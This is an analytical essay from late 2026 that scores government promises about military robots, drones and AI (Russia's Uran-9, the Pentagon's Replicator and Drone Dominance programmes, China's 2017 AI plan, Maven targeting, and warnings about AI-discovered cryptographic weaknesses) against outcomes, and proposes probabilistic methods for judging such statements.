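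A third way to read "combat power" is by what the weapons destroy. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, quoted by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), attributes up to 70% of weapons and equipment losses in the war to drones. By that measure Russia may well have passed 30%, but mostly with cheap remote-controlled aircraft that it bought in a hurry for the war, and with little help from the robot vehicles its planners had been promoting. A forecaster in 2016 who dismissed the target as propaganda would have been right about the vehicles but would have badly underestimated the share of the fighting that machines would do by 2025.

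### The Uran-9 in Syria

The most famous of those vehicles was the Uran-9, a 12-tonne tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. An operator drives it by radio from another vehicle, so its performance depends heavily on how far away that vehicle can be. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* gives the official control range as 1.8 miles (about 2.9 km). The American Foreign Policy Council gives a figure of up to six kilometres for a team of the robots.

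Russia tested the Uran-9 robot in Syria. In April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results to a conference at a naval academy in St Petersburg. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* covered them in English. Operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away among buildings, according to the American Foreign Policy Council, or 300 to 400 metres according to The National Interest. They lost control of it seventeen times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The suspension also broke repeatedly.

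The performance score is between 5% and 17%, depending on which claimed and measured ranges are compared. This comparison is a little unfair, since the official figure presumably assumed open ground, and buildings and hills block radio signals. But a town is the first place an army would want to send a robot. Anisimov's evidence is unusually good because it went against the interests of the ministry he worked for.

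### Replicator

The clearest American target is Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced on 28 August 2023 as a way to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. A week later she said the goal was to field autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" in several domains, including air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to afford losing them. Hicks gave a quantity, a stage (fielding) and a deadline, which is more than most officials do. The latest date her statement allows is August 2025.

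Officials sounded confident as the deadline approached. Hicks said in August 2024 that production was on track, according to Responsible Statecraft. In June 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, testified that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office central to the effort, used nearly the same words in its testimony. Neither piece of testimony can be scored, because both could be true however many systems had been delivered. Such vagueness two months before the deadline was a warning sign.

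At a public event on 21 August 2025, T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator until that summer, said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left and had put thousands more on contract (Brookings, *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025). He counted this as "sort of mission accomplished". The Pentagon declined to give figures when asked, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is secret, but The Washington Times (2025) also reports that it is apparently in the hundreds.

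These accounts are less independent than they look. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes the statement that only hundreds had arrived to "one former defense official" and links to the Brookings event, so that official is presumably Allen. However, DefenseScoop reports that several current and former officials gave the same impression. Allen also had no reason to understate his own team's work, and the Pentagon would probably have said so if it had reached thousands.

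"Multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means at most 999, so the score is below 50% and could be as low as 10%. Allen had left a couple of months before the deadline, so later deliveries may have raised the total somewhat.

His former colleagues have a reasonable defence. Aditi Kumar, who had been second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, said at the same event that the team deliberately gambled on new firms that might not reach large numbers within two years, and spent much of its money on software that would let one commander direct many drones. Hicks had said at the outset that Replicator was about changing the Pentagon's culture as much as its technology, so this was not an excuse invented after the deadline. But it is a separate claim, and almost impossible to score. It is also unknown outside the government whether the drones suited a war in the Pacific. The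 DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), finished in September, examined that question but is entirely classified.

### After Replicator

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). That group leads work on larger attack drones, while the Drone Dominance Program buys small ones, according to testimony at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026). Both programmes have their own targets.

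One of those targets has already come due. After a competition that ended in March 2026, eleven companies received orders for 22,320 FPV drones and were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, checked the programme's public order tracker on 25 August, more than five months later, and found that 13,440 drones, or 60%, had been delivered. Only three companies had finished. Some companies' delivered drones were all still awaiting inspection, so fewer than 13,440 were ready for units to use. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries and chips made outside China, since American law forbids the military to buy the Chinese parts that Russia and Ukraine use. The programme's managers knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would end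 it, much as Polaris's managers had hoped that working urgently would produce a missile.

The order tracker improves on Replicator because anyone could look up each company's shortfall. It also helps in judging the older target, Hicks's promise of "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems. Strictly, FPV drones should not count towards it, because most have a human pilot. If they do count, the Pentagon passed the target by the summer of 2026, about a year late.

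The programme's larger goal is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports orders for about 30,000 drones after the first competition, which may include later additions to Roblin's figure, and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second. Together, these orders would cover about 45% of the goal, though far fewer drones would have been delivered.

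Other totals have to be broken down before anyone can use them. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to Central Command, its headquarters for the Middle East. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 of these were for stopping enemy drones, just over 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were unmanned boats and submarines. Only the last two groups, about 1,400 systems, fit Replicator's vision, so counting all 25,000 toward it would overstate progress by a factor of about eighteen.

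In July 2025 Hegseth had also ordered that every Army squad have small attack drones by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, Breaking Defense reported. That deadline passed on 30 September. The delivery figures make full success doubtful, but there is no public count of equipped squads, so this target is unscored. The most recent promise is that an Autonomous Warfare Command will reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). That deadline has not yet passed.

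### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent commanders a six-page AI strategy, published under the name of the Department of War (2026), which is now the Pentagon's secondary title. It has more dates than most strategies, and the fixed ones have all passed:

| Due | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 8 February | Each service and command names three AI projects to speed up and an officer to lead AI integration |
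| 10 March | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI staff |
| 9 April | The chief AI office sets benchmarks for whether models are "objective" |
| 8 July | New contracts for AI services include language allowing "any lawful use" |
| 9 July | Military users take part in first demonstrations of seven leading projects |

Most of these orders concern internal paperwork, which outsiders can't check, so they have no score. The demonstrations matter more. One of the seven projects, Agent Network, is meant to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for planning and choosing targets. Eleven days before the deadline, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool that sounds like part of Agent Network. The word "aims" leaves open whether the people who will use the tool have demonstrated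 it.

Hegseth also told the chief AI office to get the latest models to troops within 30 days of their public release. This can be partly checked on GenAI.mil, the portal that gives about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI. When the Pentagon opened it in December 2025, it had only Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Any version of either released between January and the end of July therefore missed the 30-day mark on that portal, though the order set no date for the rule to start.

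Claude did not reach the portal at all. Anthropic, its developer, wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. The department then declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products, a step that a federal judge ruled illegal in August. The delay had little to do with engineering. A forecaster who considered only technical readiness would have expected all four models on the portal within weeks.

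The strategy also calls for models "at all classification levels", but the versions of ChatGPT and Grok announced in August were cleared only for data up to the sensitive unclassified level. Oversight has grown more slowly than access to the models. By February 2026, the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts, according to GAO figures reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The vacancies suggest that official tests are less likely to show whether the new systems work.

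### China's plan of 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It is mainly an industrial plan. It called for the "core" AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time) by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025.

China met both figures. For 2020, the consultancy iResearch put the industry at about 150 billion yuan, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, put it at about 300 billion. The estimates differ largely because they depend on which companies count as "core", but the target was met or nearly met on either. In July 2023 a deputy industry minister gave the size as 500 billion yuan, 25% above the 2025 target and about two and a half years early. The plan also set targets for "related" industries of 1 trillion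 yuan by 2020 and 5 trillion by 2025. These are better left unscored, because the result depends on which companies count as related, such as whether to include a carmaker that uses AI to inspect its paintwork.

The claims about quality were bolder. China's AI as a whole was to be in step with the most advanced in the world by 2020, and some of its technologies and applications were to lead the world by 2025. China met the 2020 target in face recognition, where its companies had been near the top of the American government's accuracy tests, but not in large language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and Chinese laboratories announced models of similar size only the following year.

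The 2025 goal has held up better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's best from a few months earlier, and let anyone download it. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, are Chinese, while the strongest models overall are American and some months ahead. China met the goal of leading in "some technologies", which was an easy one, but would have failed a stricter goal of leading in the most capable models. People who took the plan literally in 2017 were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it as a slogan.

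None of this establishes what the Chinese armed forces have in service. The plan calls for AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment, but gives no numbers or dates. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University found 343 AI contracts in the military's public purchasing records for 2020 and estimated its AI spending at over $1.6 billion a year. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. These contracts and tenders show only what the military has ordered or sought to buy, and Beijing has not promised to put such systems into service by any particular date.

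### A thousand targets in a day

Maven is the American military's best-known AI system. Palantir, an American software company, supplies the current version, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes as a platform that analyses and combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

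That is one target every 86 seconds, a pace that would overwhelm a small staff working by hand. But it measures how fast an entire armed force could attack, including its aircraft, missiles and planners, so it is weak evidence of Maven's contribution. Armed forces also usually prepare long target lists before a war starts. To assess the software, outsiders would need to know how many of the 1,000 targets Maven had found, how many of those the operators had identified correctly, and how many the same staff could have handled without it. The Pentagon has not released any of these figures.

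A strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

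If the intelligence was out of date, a person with a paper file could have made the same mistake. But at one target every 86 seconds, people have less time to notice it, so the speed that officials admire may also be part of the problem. Maven's performance score stays blank because there is a count of targets but no success rate. For Patriot, the Army published a success rate in 1991, which auditors could then challenge in detail.

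### Money, adoption and machines

Governments met their financial targets more often than their targets for fielded systems. China met both of its scoreable industry targets, one of them years early. Governments met none of the three scoreable targets for putting machines into service on a strict reading, and only Russia met its target on a loose one. They did no better on targets for adopting AI. The Pentagon's 30-day rule is the only one of these that outsiders can check, and the Pentagon did not meet it on its main portal for most of 2026.

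These few cases are weak evidence that money targets are easier to meet than fielding targets, especially since the money targets are all Chinese and the fielding targets are Russian and American, so the difference might lie in the countries. Replicator allows a small comparison within one programme. A moderator at Brookings put its funding at roughly half a billion dollars a year, close to the billion-dollar total that officials had sought over two years, but it delivered fewer than half the planned drones. Money targets are easier partly because private companies and their customers supplied most of China's growth, whereas a fielded drone needs a factory, parts, an inspector and a trained unit, any of which can be late.

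| Target or claim | Kind | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: 30% robotic by 2025 | Quantity | Drones were over 99% of listed items delivered in 2024; no count of robotic vehicles | Met on the loosest reading, almost certainly missed on the strictest |
| Uran-9: control from 2.9–6 km | Performance | 300–500 metres among buildings | 5–17% |
| Replicator: multiple thousands by August 2025 | Quantity | Hundreds | 10–50%; about a year late if piloted drones count |
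| Drone Dominance: 22,320 FPV drones within 4½ months | Quantity | 13,440 after more than five months | At most 60% |
| Attack drones for every Army squad by September 2026 | Quantity | No public count | Blank |
| Pentagon: latest AI models within 30 days | Adoption | ChatGPT and Grok reached the main portal on 31 August 2026 | Missed there until at least that date |
| China: core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020 | Money | About 150–300 billion | 100–200% |
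| China: core AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025 | Money | 500 billion by July 2023 | 125%, about 2½ years early |
| China: level with the world's best by 2020 | Performance | True of face recognition, false of language models | Partly true |
| China: some technologies lead the world by 2025 | Performance | Open-weight models do | True on the loose reading |
| Maven: over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Performance | Pace reported, accuracy unreleased | Blank |

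## Judging a new government statement about AI

Officials have much the same motives when they talk about AI as when they talk about missiles, so most of the rules for judging statements about missiles also apply to AI. But AI differs from earlier weapons in several ways that affect how well a statement predicts actual capability.

Private companies build the strongest models, so a minister who talks about the latest AI is often repeating what a company told the government. The company has its own reasons to impress or reassure. Bush's Patriot figures had the same weakness.

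Outsiders can test a released model within days, but nobody outside Russia has measured Avangard in the eight years since Putin called it invulnerable. An official who exaggerates about a released model may therefore be caught within a week, so claims about released models are better evidence than claims about secret ones. Unreleased models are harder to check, even for invited experts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the reasoning.

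A second copy of an AI model also costs almost nothing beyond the computers that run it, whereas a second missile costs nearly as much as the first. A state can acquire a strong model overnight by downloading or stealing it, so a forecaster who watches only the state's own laboratories could miss the change.

Getting AI into the armed forces, however, is still slow and mostly hidden. Someone has to clear the software for secret networks and connect it to old equipment, and soldiers have to learn when to trust it. Officials said ChatGPT and Grok would soon be on the Pentagon's main portal, but the tools arrived almost nine months later.

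### A model, a user and a result

Suppose a minister says, "Our AI gives our commanders a decisive advantage." The minister is claiming that a strong model exists, that the military uses it, and that using it changes results in war. Each claim needs different evidence. Independent tests can support the claim about the model. To judge the claim about military use, a forecaster would want to know which units have the software and how often they use it. The claim about war requires a comparison with how the same forces would have done without the AI, which governments almost never publish.

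If a forecaster gives the model a 90% chance of being as strong as the minister implies, a 40% chance of regular military use if it is, and a 25% chance of a decisive effect if troops use it regularly, the minister's whole claim has a 9% chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could reasonably believe the model is strong and still doubt the claim as a whole. Maven, the American targeting system, is in regular military use, but no published result shows whether it has had a decisive effect.

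Officials can combine such claims without saying anything false about the technology. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, and two other government bodies issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography. They said that American models had solved some previously unsolved mathematics problems, which is true and easy to check. They also called the United States the world leader in cybersecurity. That claim is about how well people defend networks, and a model's success in mathematics is little evidence for it.

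### When a discount goes out of date

Someone who has studied Sarmat and the T-14 will probably assume by habit that any official claim is exaggerated. With AI this assumption can be badly wrong, because the technology may improve so quickly that a claim that overstates its capability in January understates it by December.

The best-known measurements of this growth come from METR. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. (The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the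 other gives a misleading growth rate.)

If an official overstates the horizon by a factor of *k* and the trend continues, the claim comes true after

3.6 × log₂(*k*) months

A government statement that overstates an AI capability twofold becomes true in under four months, and one that overstates it tenfold becomes true in about a year. By contrast, the R-7 missile never reached the range that the Soviet government claimed for it in 1957.

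The same arithmetic applies to evidence that an official's claim is exaggerated. A careful test from six months ago understates today's horizon by a factor of about three, and one from two years ago by a factor of about 100. A forecaster should therefore check the date of such evidence before discounting the claim.

These measurements have limits, though, because a 50% success rate is far too low for many military jobs and most of METR's tasks involve software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer,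 and warned that progress on other tasks might not have sped up as much.

This suggests that claims about what models can do in code, mathematics and hacking deserve much less skepticism than a missile deadline. Even a claim that sounds absurd may come true later. METR's figures give no evidence that armies adopt software faster than they used to, so claims about military use should be treated with as much skepticism as before.

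### What outsiders can observe

An official can't easily hide everything that a large AI programme needs.

| Evidence | What to look for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders, customs records, makers' accounts | Smuggled chips, and what the buyer runs on them |
| Data centres and power | Buildings, cooling equipment and substations in satellite images; grid permits | Who uses the computers |
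| Contracts | Renewals, training and maintenance | Whether the software helps |
| Tests of released models | Independent scores on tasks the developer has not seen | Anything unreleased |
| Export rules | What a government stops its own firms from selling | Whether it has judged the technology correctly |

Electrical power is a particularly good check on claims about the size of a computing cluster. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, leading AI chips of 2023, needs roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. If an official announces such a cluster at a site with a 30-megawatt connection, only about a fifth of the chips could run at once. The number of launch pads at Plesetsk similarly limited Khrushchev's missile force.

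A first contract shows that someone in the ministry liked a demonstration. A renewal two years later, with money for training, is better evidence of use because the ministry has seen the product by then. But it may also renew because replacing the supplier would be too much trouble.

Export rules show what a government believes. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has adjusted the rules several times. Because American companies lost sales as a result, the restrictions are stronger evidence than speeches would be that officials think the chips matter, though the officials could be wrong.

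### Will China lead by 2030?

China's 2017 plan set a goal for its AI theory, technology and applications to lead the world overall by 2030, and for China to become the main centre of AI innovation. This is the best-known official claim of AI leadership with a date. (The American agencies promised "continued U.S. leadership" in their December statement but gave no year, so there is nothing to score.)

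On a strict reading, the goal is met only if independent testers find that the strongest publicly available model at the end of 2030 is Chinese. A loose reading requires only that China lead in several important fields.

The plan's quality goals for 2020 and 2025 give a starting estimate of the chance that China will meet the 2030 goal. China met neither on a strict reading, which gives a chance of 1/4 (odds of 1 to 3) under Laplace's rule, and both on a loose reading, which gives 3/4. Two cases from one plan are a very short record, and the 2025 goal was less ambitious than the 2030 one.

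The forecaster then adds newer evidence. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, an unnamed source cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. At METR's doubling rate, that gap makes the leader's time horizon about 1.8 times as long. A small gap is more likely if China is going to take the lead, but a country can also stay three months behind for years. The source also had a reason to make the gap sound small, because they were complaining that a pause in research was delaying American companies. If the chance of seeing a gap this small is 60% when China will lead in 2030 and 40% when it won't, the evidence multiplies the odds of a Chinese lead by 1.5.

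American chip restrictions, by contrast, lower the odds that China will lead. If the restrictions have a 50% chance of still holding back Chinese laboratories in late 2026 when China will lead, and an 80% chance when it won't, they multiply the odds by about 0.63. The strict odds become 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.63, or about 0.31, which is a probability of 24%. This is close to the starting 25% because the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out.

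The goal is much more likely to be met if it is read loosely. Chinese companies already make the best open-weight models. If that is three times as likely when the loose goal will be met as when it won't, the odds of meeting it rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and the probability from 75% to 90%.

Read strictly, the statement has perhaps a 10% to 40% chance of proving true. The range is wide because four years at the current pace would mean about thirteen doublings, and nobody knows whether the pace will last that long or which country would gain if it slowed. Even if China had the strongest model, that would not show that its armed forces used it well.

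### "No immediate and widespread threat"

The second statement is harder to judge because the most important evidence is secret. In their joint statement of 2 December, the three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They judged that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, NSA (2026) told the operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat".

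Both statements can be true, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, read them as the government disagreeing with its own code-breakers. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. A distant threat can still justify hurrying, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a secret has to last ten years, switching takes three, and a practical attack arrives in eight. An attacker could then read today's messages two years too early, and those sent just before the switch is finished five years too early.

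In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the undisclosed weaknesses did not affect the new American standards and were unrelated to the papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Those papers, which are easy to confuse with the secret discoveries, concern the mathematics behind the new standards.

A real discovery almost certainly exists, and a probability above 95% seems fair. Two rival companies say that their researchers separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the NSA confirmed the disclosures. AI companies gain from looking powerful, but the NSA has a reason not to exaggerate, because it gathers intelligence by reading other people's messages and loses some of that ability when everyone changes their encryption. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government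 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but a secret weakness would leave little evidence.

The public clues about how serious the discovery is are weak. Soghoian (2026) collects several in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at the methods singled out in the NSA's guidance and inferred that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe the listed methods as weakened and that none of them were approved for national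 security systems, so the list is a poor guide to what the companies found.

A forecaster needs a question that will have an answer, such as whether anyone without a quantum computer will publicly break a full-size key of a cryptographic standard that websites widely used in 2026 by the end of 2030. Many mathematical attacks never become practical, so this example starts with a 20% probability if a discovery exists. The percentages here are again invented.

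| Evidence | If the answer is yes | If it is no | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials see no immediate, widespread threat | 85% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Officials urge a faster switch | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The two companies speed up their own switch | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Companies pause cryptography research | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

The reassurance gets a ratio close to 1 because officials would want to prevent a panic in either case. The urging is also weak evidence, since the NSA had other reasons to urge speed. One deadline for national security systems was 1 January, and an order by President Trump in June had set others for 2030, 2031 and 2035 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Someone could defend a higher ratio because Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher quoted by Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, called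 such a warning "quite rare".

The companies' plans are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they would replace their cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Doing this in a hurry is expensive and, as Soghoian warns, can take important systems down. The companies know what they found, and would be less likely to accept that risk if the finding had little practical importance. But this is still a promise, due by 30 June 2027, and can be scored like any other.

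According to Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the NSA may have been worried about what the models would find next. The pause probably also reflects the same secret information as the faster switch, so its ratio is only 1.5.

The official statements multiply the odds by about 1.1 and raise the probability from 20% to 21%. The acts then multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the probability to about 55%. If the acts overlap more than the table assumes and their combined ratio should be only 2, the final probability is 35%. In either case, nearly all the evidence comes from the acts.

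The companies' actions also support the reassurance. A company that knew criminals could already read its traffic would be unlikely to give itself until the middle of 2027 to fix the problem. Suppose the initial estimate of the chance of an immediate, widespread threat is 5%, and the companies would choose such a timetable 10% of the time if the threat were real and 40% of the time if it were not. Seeing the timetable then lowers the estimate to about 1%.

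Some of the week's other news adds little evidence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply, but investors were reacting to the same public warnings. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. These agencies and companies are independent sources only if they examined the discoveries themselves.

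The next useful evidence may come from NIST, the agency that sets American civilian standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October, sets out NIST's plan for the switch. The plan advises against using RSA and elliptic curves, the two main older methods, after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). On 3 December NIST (2026) called for a re-evaluation, and Soghoian reports that a faster timetable will follow soon. An agency that rewrites a schedule within weeks of publishing it has probably learned something important. If NIST is 70% likely to move the date to 2028 or earlier when a practical attack is coming, and 30% likely when one is not, then such a move would raise the forecast from 55% to about 74%. A date later than 2028 would lower it to about 34%.

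### Does talk of a race start one?

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of cost that a leader can take on: making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, spending money that can't be recovered, accepting a cost that continues over time, or paying up front for something that later earns the money back. The companies' 2027 date is a promise that would be embarrassing to break, and each further week of the research pause adds to a continuing cost.

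One of CSET's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. The study treats this as a signal of restraint because Anthropic gave up an early lead. But a signal works only if the audience notices it and knows what the sender gave up. Officials in Beijing could easily read the current research pause as an American attempt to keep a new code-breaking weapon secret.

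In an earlier CSET study, *Mainframes* (2020), Imbrie and three colleagues analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years to see how people describe AI competition. The number that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles fell. So some of the apparent rise in talk of an AI race came from growth in writing about AI generally. The articles are too old, and too few of them are speeches, to show how ministers talk now.

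Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Leaders who believe a rival is racing have reason to speed up, skip safety work and refuse to cooperate. The rival sees this and responds in the same way, which seems to confirm the original belief. Khrushchev's missile boasts and the American build-up that followed are a fair precedent.

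One reply is that the competition is real and will continue even if officials avoid the word "race". Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, took a middle position in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that countries might still rush unsafe systems into service because they believed they were in one. This seems the strongest version of the argument, because it holds even if the rivalry is real.

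Soghoian uses this argument in the dispute over cryptography. Geo News quotes him as saying that restrictions will fail because foreign companies will do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He may well be right, and the labs similarly wrote that American laboratories were not the only ones. But people can use the same reasoning against almost any pause, whatever the risk. The companies also paused only one kind of research, so the 90-day estimate does not mean that a two-month pause has used up most of the American lead.

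The effect of rhetoric is hard to measure because governments that talk about a race usually have other reasons to compete. Forecasting is also difficult because a prediction can affect whether it comes true. If American officials believe that China will lead in AI by 2030, they may spend enough to prevent it, and the claim will later look exaggerated. It therefore helps to check whether budgets and rules changed after a statement, as well as whether the statement came true.

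### A short checklist

1. Write down the loosest and strictest readings, and the date on which to judge them.
2. Give separate probabilities to the model, its use by the armed forces and its effect in war.
3. Find out whether the speaker has seen the evidence or is repeating a company's account.
4. Check how old the contrary evidence is, especially for code, mathematics and hacking.
5. Look for an act that would have been too expensive if the claim were false, and count linked acts only once.
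6. Choose the likelihood ratios for the next piece of evidence before it arrives.
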